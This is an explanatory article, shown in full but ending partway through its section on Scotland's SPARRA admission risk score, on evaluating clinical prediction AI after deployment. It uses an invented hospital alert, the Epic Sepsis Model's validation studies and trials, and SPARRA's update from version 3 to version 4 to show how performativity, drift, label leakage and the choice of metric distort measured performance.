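# Evaluating AI systems after they are already in use

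## What an evaluator lacks once a system is in use

Evaluating an AI system after deployment means measuring how well it works, or what effect it has, when people already rely on it. Developers do most of their testing earlier, on stored data or in controlled trials, before anyone acts on the output. Later testing takes place under real conditions, but the evaluator may need evidence from before the launch that nobody gathered. This problem affects simple risk scores as much as large language models, and hospitals are a good example. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of the US hospitals surveyed had predictive AI in their electronic records system in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Predictive AI here means software that estimates how likely something is to happen to a patient.

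Suppose a hospital switched on one such alert two years ago. The software came with the records system, as it does in most hospitals. It scores every patient on the general wards for the risk of deteriorating, meaning death or an emergency move to intensive care within a day, and it pages a nurse when the score passes a set threshold. The board now asks the quality department whether the alert is any good. (The hospital and all its numbers are invented.)

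The department has no usable baseline measurement of how things went without the alert or with an earlier version of it. Death rates from before the launch exist, but the hospital also hired more night nurses that year, so a fall in deaths could be due to the alert or the extra nurses. Nobody first ran the software in silent mode, recording its scores for current patients without showing them to staff. So nobody knows how well the scores predicted events before nurses began responding to them.

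The department also cannot be sure which version of the model it would be testing. The vendor updates the model along with the rest of the records system, sometimes through a silent update, a change in behavior that the vendor does not publicly tie to a named version and date. The hospital's log gives the time of each alert and the patient but no version number, so two years of alerts might come from one version or several.

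When a nurse responds early to a software warning, as the hospital intends, she may prevent the collapse that the software predicted, and the correct warning then appears in the record as a false alarm. Researchers call this performativity, meaning that people change a predicted outcome by acting on the prediction. Doctors may also order tests mainly for flagged patients, so illness in the others is never recorded. This problem is known as selective labels.

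### Three questions inside one

"Is it any good?" could mean at least three things: whether the alert is accurate, whether it has changed since the launch, or whether patients do better because the hospital uses it.

To judge accuracy, the department needs scores paired with the patients' later outcomes. To detect a change, it needs an earlier measurement made in a comparable way. To show a benefit, it needs some estimate of how similar patients would have fared without the alert, which scores alone cannot provide. The board presumably cares most about the benefit, but the available data mostly concern accuracy, so the department may be tempted to report an accuracy figure as if it showed a benefit.

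We need a few standard measures to see how much the answers can differ. Suppose the wards treat 1,000 patients, 50 of whom deteriorate. Assume for now that nobody acts on the alerts.

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the alert flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, here 40 of 135, or about 30%.

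An alert that correctly classifies 80% of sick patients and 90% of well ones is still wrong seven times out of ten when it goes off, because well patients outnumber sick ones by 19 to 1. Among 1,000 patients, it gives 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones. On a ward where 500 of 1,000 patients deteriorate, the same alert gives 400 correct alerts and 50 false ones, a PPV of 89%. A PPV measured in intensive care is therefore a poor guide to the PPV on a general ward. The percentage of patients classified correctly is misleading when the outcome is rare. This alert scores 89.5% when 5% of patients deteriorate, while software that never alerted would score 95%.

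All of these figures depend on the threshold. Lowering it raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold because it is based on how the scores rank patients. It is the probability that a random patient who deteriorated has a higher score than a random patient who did not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 50 sick and 950 well patients make 47,500 possible pairs, and an AUROC of 0.85 means that the sick patient has the higher score in about 40,400 of them. A rarer outcome does not by itself change the AUROC, which is convenient for comparing hospitals but also means that most pages can be false alarms even when the AUROC is respectable.

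The AUROC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a calibrated system, about 20% of the patients scored at 20% deteriorate. If every score were halved, the ranking and therefore the AUROC would stay the same, but about 20% of the patients with a displayed risk of 10% would deteriorate. This matters a good deal if doctors read the score as a risk and use it to decide on treatment.

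### How a system can pass one test and fail another

If nurses respond to all 135 flagged patients and prevent 20 of the 40 deteriorations that would otherwise have occurred among them, the hospital's records will show 30 patients who deteriorated, 20 of them flagged. Measured sensitivity drops from 80% to 67% and PPV from 30% to 15%. The software is the same and 20 patients have avoided deteriorating, but an evaluator who looks only at accuracy would report that the alert has become much worse.

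*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) notes that a lower AUROC after deployment may mean that a model transfers badly to new patients, or that it helped and the events that still occur are hard to predict. The paper also points out that the European Medicines Agency's reflection paper on AI recommends planned monitoring of predictive performance only, which would not distinguish between the two explanations.

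The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose experienced nurses had already noticed all 40 patients whom the alert flagged correctly. The alert then changes nothing, except that staff spend time on 95 false alarms. Its sensitivity is still 80%, and every accuracy measure looks fine.

Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, used simulated data and real data from the design of a hospital early warning system to examine when accuracy figures from past records can be used to estimate a reduction in bad outcomes. They found that this works only under strong assumptions, and that otherwise the figures give at most a best-case bound. For the invented hospital, the bound would be 40 events prevented per 1,000 patients, reached only if treatment always works and no nurse would have noticed anything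 without the alert. The true number could be anywhere from 40 down to zero, or negative if false alarms pull staff away from sicker patients. To narrow this range, the department needs a comparison with patients whose care the alert did not influence, and it has none after two years of hospital-wide use.

### Drift

The alert may also have drifted. Drift is a change over time in a system's behavior or measured performance, and it can have several causes. The system itself may change because it gets a new model or threshold, or because a laboratory starts reporting a blood test in different units. The population may change, for instance when the hospital opens a day clinic and the wards fill with sicker people. Or the link between inputs and outcomes may change because a new treatment or disease alters the risk that goes with a given pulse and blood pressure. The nurses' work arguably changes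 this link too, since the same vital signs lead to fewer collapses once somebody intervenes.

These causes can look identical from the outside. Each of the last four rows below starts from the table above and changes one thing.

| What happened after launch (per 1,000 patients) | Deteriorated | Alerts | Correct alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 135 | 40 | 30% |
| An update made the alert noisier | 50 | 268 | 40 | 15% |
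| The wards took in healthier patients | 20 | 114 | 16 | 14% |
| A new infection gave fewer warning signs | 50 | 112 | 17 | 15% |
| Nurses prevented half of the flagged events | 30 | 135 | 20 | 15% |

A department that knows only that PPV has halved cannot tell a bad update from a success. If it also had monthly counts of alerts and of deteriorating patients, going back to the launch, it could tell all four explanations apart. In a real hospital, several of these things would happen at once and the counts would be much noisier, so the explanations would be harder to separate. The counts are easy to keep but often impossible to reconstruct later, which is a large part of why a missing baseline is a problem.

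Statisticians have worked on the harder version of the problem, where staff keep treating the patients whom the model flags. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) showed that valid monitoring is still possible if it compares similar patients and one of two conditions holds. Either treated and untreated patients with the same recorded features would have fared alike without treatment, or the bias from selective treatment stays constant over time. Feng and colleagues applied their procedure to a calculator of the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery and detected that its calibration had worsened during the COVID-19 pandemic. The quality department could not confirm either condition from its alert log, so any result it got from the method would depend on an unconfirmed assumption. *Designing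 monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) adds that average accuracy or AUROC, which evaluators usually monitor, is not necessarily the best measure, and that researchers have studied monitoring far less than model development.

### How developed the practice is

Chang and colleagues found that 79% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 reported some evaluation or monitoring after implementation, and 58% reported it for all or most of their models. Another 18% answered "don't know". The question was new in 2024, so there is no trend to report. About half of the hospitals surveyed responded, usually through the person who knew most about their information technology. A "yes" could mean anything from a yearly look at alert counts to a controlled comparison, so the figures are probably best read as an upper limit on serious evaluation. Fierce Healthcare's *Not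 enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* covered a study with a narrower measure, which found that 61% of hospitals using such models had tested accuracy on data from their own organization and 44% had tested for bias.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest account of the practice that isn't limited to a single industry. The report, also known as NIST AI 800-4, comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025, one with 33 participants from federal agencies, one with 26 invited outside experts, and one with 157 members of a NIST consortium. Staff took notes instead of recording the sessions, and two reviewers sorted the statements by theme.

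The report divides monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operations: is the service consistent across its infrastructure?
- human factors: is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs of high quality?
- security: can it withstand attack and misuse?
- compliance: does it follow the relevant laws and rules?
- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

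The quality department's problems fall mostly under functionality and human factors. One gap in current practice that Rao and colleagues list under functionality is setting performance baselines and thresholds for how far a system may stray from them before someone steps in. One participant asked, "Were performance baselines established?" The same category includes the difficulty of detecting drift, the cost of tracking a system over long periods, and a shortage of reliable correct answers to check outputs against, since these often arrive late or never. Under human factors, Rao and colleagues note too little research on feedback loops between systems and their users. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which they interpret as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the category.

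Other obstacles apply to all six categories. Participants said that there are no trusted standards for monitoring methods and that it is often unclear what to measure. They described vendors releasing new versions faster than customers can adapt their checks. A model's developer may not know how customers use it, and a customer may not know what is inside it. Participants also said that monitoring is expensive, qualified staff are scarce, and companies have little reason to report incidents or disclose information that could embarrass them. Some very basic questions remain open, including who should do the monitoring, how often, and how it differs from an audit.

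The report has clear limits as evidence. It collects the difficulties described by practitioners who chose to attend, so it cannot show how often monitoring fails or how much harm results. It concentrates on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, so some of it applies only loosely to a hospital risk score. Its literature review stopped at June 2025. The report also catalogs problems without recommending methods, so a hospital quality department would find its own difficulties described accurately but little guidance on what to do next.

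Later NIST publications have not filled that gap. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute, describes an August 2026 draft of a four-stage method for organizations to build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people about handling AI incidents, and lists monitoring and collecting evidence among the tasks still to do. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the agency's current term for AI. Another NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until February 2027 and concerns uplift, which usually means how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. In early December 2026, NIST's list of AI news included no direct successor to the monitoring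 report.

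## The Epic Sepsis Model in United States hospitals

Hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, a real alert much like the invented one. It scores patients for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis, and prompt treatment improves the odds of survival, so a reliable warning even a few hours ahead would be valuable. Epic Systems developed the model and includes it in the electronic records system it sells, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

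Epic released version 1 in 2018. It is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs such as vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses and medication orders, and turns the sum into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score at which staff see an alert. Epic developed and tested the formula on more than 400,000 patient encounters (visits or stays) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. In Epic's tests, the model had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 and a PPV of 16%. Yasir Tarabichi, a lung specialist at the MetroHealth hospital system in Cleveland, quoted these figures in a talk to other hospitals. In *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi (2021) asked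 where the data was, given that over 100 institutions were using the model.

### The 2021 test at Michigan

Three years after the model's release, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published a large independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital system between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. External validation means testing a model on data from a place or period that its developer did not use to build it.

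Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18% of the total), of which 843 involved sepsis, giving a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%. An alert might have helped the 183 flagged patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or about one patient for every 38 flagged hospitalizations.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) later noted in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that the study left out hospitalizations in which clinicians could have received an alert. A doctor's response to an alert can change the patient's course, the evidence researchers later use to decide who had sepsis, and the model's next scores, so excluding these hospitalizations makes the study close to a silent-mode test on old records.

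Epic objected in an emailed statement, quoted in a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures. The company's representative wrote that the analysis ignored the tuning that should come before real use, and that the threshold was relatively low, suited to a team that "wants to cast a wide net". The point about the threshold is weak because Epic itself recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, as Kamran and colleagues report. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would have missed more than the 67% of sepsis cases the model already missed, and it would not have changed the AUROC of 0.63. The point about tuning is harder to assess, but version 1 had fixed weights, so tuning presumably meant choosing a threshold and a workflow more than improving how the model ranked patients.

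The more serious dispute is over what counts as sepsis. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and it dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that "people bill differently across services and hospitals" and that clinicians miss sepsis. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will recognize sepsis, rather than sepsis itself. The Michigan team counted a case as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a diagnosis code along with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating, and told the University of Michigan that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

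A later study shows how much the choice of sepsis definition alone can change the model's measured performance. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) collected scores from version 2 of the model for 198,494 encounters at the nine Mass General Brigham hospitals and compared them with three standard definitions of sepsis.

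| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Every row uses the same scores and the same patients. For version 1, Dutta and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cull and colleagues that used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. So Epic probably reported honest results for an easier task. Those results would still have misled a hospital that bought the alert to find sepsis before its doctors did.

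Version 1 also behaved differently across hospitals and over time. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, it did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a jump in alerts when COVID-19 arrived, even though canceled operations had left the hospitals with fewer patients. This is a form of drift caused by changes in the patients rather than the software.

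### How doctors' orders leak into the score

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The antibiotic order is one of the model's inputs, so the score rises past the threshold at 12:15. At 1 p.m. the patient's test results meet the formal criteria for sepsis. In the data, this looks like a correct warning 45 minutes ahead, although the doctor already suspected sepsis before the score rose. Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain information about the answer.

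Kamran and colleagues measured how much of version 1's accuracy came from predictions of this kind. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. For each hospitalization they took the highest score before a cutoff, because an alert fires the first time a score passes the threshold. They then moved the cutoff earlier.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
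|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The first row has no clinical use because it credits the model for high scores given after the patient already had sepsis. The second row uses the 2021 study's approach and has nearly the same AUROC. For the third row, the researchers also dropped every prediction made after the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use to judge how severe sepsis is). In the remaining period, when a warning might have given the doctor new information, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

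The third row differs so much from the second because, in 85% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, doctors placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

An earlier cutoff also leaves any model with less information, so not all of the fall is due to leakage. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. Very roughly, more than half of the Epic model's fall may come from having to predict earlier, and the rest from its reliance on what doctors had done.

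An order is arguably only a rough sign that a doctor has recognized sepsis. Lactate was the first of the four orders in 47% of cases, and many lactate orders came from standard bundles that a doctor can request with a click. But the result does not depend on lactate. The AUROC was 0.53 with a cutoff at the first blood culture order and 0.55 with a cutoff at the first order for antibiotics or fluids. The study comes from a single medical center and included patients whose doctors could see alerts, though the close match with the 2021 study suggests that this made little difference.

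These results describe only version 1. Epic had released a replacement in November 2022, more than a year before the paper appeared, but many hospitals were slow to switch. In May 2025 the company counted 125 organizations using version 1 and 78 using version 2, according to Dutta and colleagues. The inputs of version 2 still include the medications a patient has received, so the leak might have remained and the new version had to be tested for it.

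### Version 2, with version 1 running unseen

Version 2 is a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Epic trained it using the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, the most common in clinical research, instead of billing codes. Hospitals can retrain it on data from their own past patients.

The largest independent test is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Georgia, and MetroHealth. Andrew Wong also worked on the 2021 study, and his coauthor Tarabichi had defended the alert against that study.

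All four systems had used version 1 for their alerts. When they switched their alerts to version 2, version 1 kept calculating scores in the background, where staff could not see them. Every patient in the study therefore has scores from both versions, so easier patients cannot be the reason one version does better. This avoids the main problem with comparing Epic's 0.83 and Michigan's 0.63, which came from different patients, years and definitions of sepsis.

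Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and threshold. The AUROC of version 1 ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and its PPV ranged from 7% to 14% at the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Version 2 | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians recognized it | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
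| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The thresholds may be the most useful figures for a hospital. Michigan had to set its alert at 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory could catch the same share with a setting of 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer cases, and the software would not have shown that it was missing them. A score of 30 does not mean a 30% risk, and it corresponds to a different level of risk at each hospital.

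The last row of the table is also important. Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores in the first hour unless a complete blood count (a routine laboratory test) is available. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. A sensitivity of 60% among the remaining patients would mean detecting about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and about 54% at Emory, where the smallest share was excluded.

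Wong and colleagues then repeated Kamran's test with a slight change. They moved sepsis onset back to the doctor's first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, if that came earlier, and counted only scores from before the new onset time. The AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, compared with 0.15 for version 1 in the earlier study. Among patients version 2 flagged correctly, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctor's first order, depending on the site.

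The Mass General Brigham study largely supports this. Dutta and colleagues found no decline for Sepsis-3 when they excluded predictions made after orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. When they excluded predictions made after the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 for the whole stay to 0.75. They report no significant degradation, which seems a bit generous given that drop. Still, 0.75 is well above 0.47, and version 2 appears to identify some patients before their doctors act.

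### What live alerts may have done to the results

Version 2's alerts were visible to staff during the four-system study, and this may have flattered it. Under the study's definition, a patient has sepsis only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics, and the patient's organ function also got worse. Suppose an alert fires for a patient with failing kidneys and no infection, and a cautious doctor responds by ordering a culture and starting antibiotics. The patient now meets the definition, and the record shows a correct alert. The software would have helped to create the evidence in its own favor. (Early treatment could also prevent sepsis and make a correct alert look false, so the bias need not all go one way.)

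The definition also produces selective labels, because a patient who had sepsis but never received a culture and antibiotics counts as healthy. An alert would ideally find these patients, but finding them would not improve either version's measured performance.

Wong and colleagues give two reasons to think the distortion was small. The share of patients with sepsis stayed close to its historical level after the switch, and staff had already been receiving alerts from version 1 under the same workflow, so the change was less abrupt than a first launch. Both support that view, but a stable share could hide a change in which patients met the definition. If version 2's alerts did affect the labels, they would have favored version 2 over version 1, which was silent.

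Running both versions silently would have solved this, but the researchers write that they could not because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Once staff rely on a system, switching it off for a few months to get a clean measurement may look unsafe, even if nobody has shown that the system helps.

The best check on the four-system study comes from hospitals that tested version 2 silently before turning it on. Mass General Brigham tested it for five and a half months and found an AUROC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 from an eleven-week silent test in 2024 at the three-hospital Tufts system near Boston. Both figures fall within the four systems' range of 0.82 to 0.92 with live alerts, so if the alerts inflated accuracy there,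 the effect was probably not large.

### One patient, hundreds of predictions

The Tufts study also found an AUROC of 0.62 using the same scores for the same patients. The two results differ because the researchers changed what they counted as one prediction.

A model that updates every 15 minutes produces 96 scores a day for each patient. The usual method, which gave the headline figures above, reduces them to one score per patient. Tuttle and colleagues first took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for the 1,049 Tufts hospitalizations with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for the other 30,902. This gave the AUROC of 0.86 and, at a threshold of 25, a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

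The per-patient method relies on hindsight, because nobody on the ward knows in advance which eight hours will precede sepsis. Suppose a patient develops sepsis on her sixth day. The alert goes off wrongly on her first and third days, then correctly four hours before onset. The per-patient method records one success and discards the two false alarms, although the nurse had to respond to all three alerts.

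Length of stay also affects the AUROC. At Tufts, the median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for patients with it. Someone who comes to the emergency department with a sprained ankle and goes home after two hours has little time to trigger a false alarm. Thousands of such patients raise the AUROC because the model correctly ranks them below the patients with sepsis, but doctors could already tell these groups apart without help.

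For the second analysis, Tuttle and colleagues started two hours after admission and moved forward an hour at a time. Each hour, they took each remaining patient's highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis followed in the next eight hours. They calculated the AUROC for each hour and averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients. The average AUROC was 0.62. The PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

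They then added a feature that many hospitals use to spare staff repeated alerts, silencing a patient's alert for eight hours after it goes off. The AUROC dropped to 0.53. An alert that fires ten hours before onset, for example, counts as false because sepsis did not follow within eight hours. It also silences the alert until two hours before onset, which covers six of the eight hours in which a warning would count as correct. This scoring is arguably too harsh, since the nurse did get a warning ten hours ahead. But the drop shows that a hospital can greatly change an alert's measured performance without changing the model.

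Other per-prediction results for version 2 are better than Tufts's. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within eight. One likely reason is that both groups used models tuned to their own hospitals, while Tufts tested the general version. Another is probably Tufts's hourly averaging, which compares a patient 40 hours into a stay only with others who are still in the hospital after 40 hours, most of whom are quite ill. If researchers instead pool all hours, giving lower scores to people who are about to go home also raises the model's AUROC.

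In all three studies, most individual alerts would be false. In the four-system study, between 1% and 4% of the scores above the threshold came within four hours of sepsis, so staff would have to check 24 to 69 of them to find one such case. Over the whole stay, the number to check fell to between 4 and 8.

The right analysis depends on what the hospital does with the alert. The per-patient figures are a reasonable guide if a high score puts the patient on a watch list until discharge, but the per-prediction figures are much closer to what a nurse experiences if a high score pages them to the bedside immediately. A hospital that sees only the AUROC of 0.86 could easily staff for six false alarms per true alarm when the actual number is 24.

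This also makes pooled results hard to interpret. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), by researchers at Northwell Health in New York, combined 22 independent studies of Epic's prediction tools. The sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65, below the range that Epic had reported, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic replied that most of the studies covered its first-generation models, and pointed to the four-system study of the current one. That reply is fair, because the review's search ended in August 2025, six months before the four-system study came out, so 0.65 mainly reflects version 1. The figure also averages over different definitions of sepsis and kinds of hospital, so no particular hospital should expect to get it. But by Epic's count, more than 100 organizations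 were still using version 1 that month, and the old results were still relevant to them.

### Whether patients do better

These accuracy figures don't measure whether the alert helps patients. The best evidence on that comes from MetroHealth, which planned its evaluation before staff saw any alerts.

The hospital first ran version 1 silently in its emergency department for nine months. At a threshold of 5, the score had a sensitivity of 89.5% and a PPV of 27% for predicting death or at least three days in intensive care among patients with a suspected infection. In 54% of cases, it crossed the threshold before the patient received antibiotics. Tarabichi and colleagues took this as a sign that an alert could save time, and tested this in a randomized trial. The last digit of each patient's internal number determined whether staff and a pharmacist saw the alert or the computer only recorded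 it.

The comparison covered 598 patients between August and December 2019. All the patients in both groups had scores that crossed the threshold, so those whose alerts were hidden provided the baseline that the invented hospital lacked.

| | Alert hidden (313 patients) | Alert shown (285 patients) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to antibiotics | 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours | 0.039 |
| Median days alive and out of the hospital | 22.5 | 24.1 | 0.011 |
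| Died in the hospital | 8.0% | 4.6% | 0.086 |
| Died within 28 days | 9.9% | 6.0% | 0.077 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the alert had no effect. Patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and at home, and both differences had p-values below the usual cutoff of 0.05. The difference in deaths did not, and could well be due to chance. The researchers had worried that the alert would increase the use of antibiotics or fluids, but they found no increase.

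This is much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but it comes from one emergency department over four months. The study also paired the alert with a notification to a pharmacist. The median time from ordering antibiotics to giving them fell too, from 0.7 hours to 0.4, which seems more likely to be due to the pharmacist than to the prediction. A hospital that installs the software without involving a pharmacist may not get the same result.

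Epic overstated the trial's results. Emily Barey, the company's director of nursing informatics, told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the patients had shorter stays and lived longer. Neither the difference in length of stay (p = 0.12) nor the difference in deaths was statistically significant. Barey also said that the trial ended early because the new workflow was so effective. Trials that stop early on good results tend to exaggerate the effect, so the benefit may be smaller than the trial found.

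Tarabichi gives several reasons why a model with an AUROC of 0.63 in Michigan could help patients in Cleveland. MetroHealth used the score only in the emergency department, where a larger share of alerts is correct, and chose a different outcome to predict. The trial also tested what the alert added to the work of doctors and pharmacists, while the Michigan study tested the score in isolation. An alert can be useful without giving a doctor new information if it gets a busy team to act on a suspicion half an hour sooner. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no faster when their hospital used the model.

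The other favorable result is weaker. Cull and colleagues compared one hospital's patients before and after it introduced an alert based on version 1, and found that the odds of dying in the hospital from sepsis were 44% lower afterward. Dutta and colleagues point out that the study used billing codes to decide who had sepsis. For example, a hospital might bill 100 cases a year as sepsis, with 20 deaths among them. If staff look harder after the launch and also bill 50 mild cases, with one death, the death rate among sepsis patients falls from 20% to 14% even though no lives were saved. Barey's claim that Epic's customers had reported a 20.6% reduction in sepsis deaths may have the same problem, since the interview includes no explanation of how they measured it.

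Many hospitals would be replacing an older alert, so the relevant comparison is with that alert. Older systems often use the SIRS criteria, a checklist of temperature, pulse, breathing rate and white blood cell count. Barey said Epic's own analysis had found that its model identified about 10% more septic patients than SIRS while alerting for 27% fewer people. At MetroHealth, version 1 had a specificity of 68%, while an earlier study elsewhere had found 13% for SIRS at a similar sensitivity. These figures come from different patients, but the gap is hard to dismiss. SIRS is easy to improve on, though, and fewer false alarms do not necessarily mean fewer deaths. A review for the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a US government body, found that recent studies do not support the use of sepsis prediction tools in general to reduce deaths or shorten hospital stays in adults.

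The MetroHealth trial and Cull's study measured whether patients benefited, but they tested version 1, which most accuracy studies found to be poor. Version 2 is clearly more accurate, but neither the four-system study nor the one at Mass General Brigham measured whether patients did better, and both call for research on that. MetroHealth randomized patients between shown and hidden alerts. Hospitals that have not yet switched to version 2 could instead randomize patients between the two versions, so that no patient would have to go without alerts.

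## A hospital admission score that prevents what it predicts

When developers update a risk score, they usually train the new version on recent patient records. If doctors were acting on the old version at the time, those records reflect its influence. Scotland's health service faces this problem with SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission), a score that estimates a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for about 80% of residents, according to Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*. Scores range from 1 to 99, according to *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*.

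General practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) can look up their patients' scores and may offer closer follow-up to people at high risk to try to prevent an emergency admission. About 395,000 Scottish residents, or 1 in 14, had an emergency admission in the year to March 2022. There is no set response to a high score, and the health service has no complete record of what GPs did because of one.

### From version 3 to version 4

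SPARRA has been in use since 2006. Version 3 was introduced in 2012 or 2013, and its formula stayed the same for a decade. It uses separate logistic regressions for four groups, including people over 75 and children under 16, and anyone who belongs to more than one group gets the highest of their scores.

*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team built version 4. They started with 468 million records of 5.8 million residents from May 2013 to April 2018, a period when GPs already had access to version 3. The team picked three dates, described each person using the previous three years of records, and checked whether the person had an emergency admission or died in the following year. They counted deaths as events because a sudden death at home would otherwise have counted as a good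 outcome. After exclusions, they had 4.8 million people and almost 12.9 million combinations of a person and a date, 9% of which were followed by an event.

Version 4 combines several models, mostly sets of decision trees. It also uses a topic model, which finds groups of diagnoses and prescriptions that tend to occur together. The team tested Version 4 on people whose records were not in the training data.

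| | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.781 | 0.799 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.357 | 0.389 |

The second measure is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity, and random scores would get about 0.09. Both gains are small, but they add up over a whole country. Among the 50,000 people each version scored highest, about 4,000 more went on to have an event in version 4's group than in version 3's. Liley and colleagues also estimate that GPs trying to prevent 3,000 admissions could intervene with about 1,500 fewer patients if they used version 4 instead of version 3. This assumes that 20% of admissions are avoidable, a figure from an earlier report.

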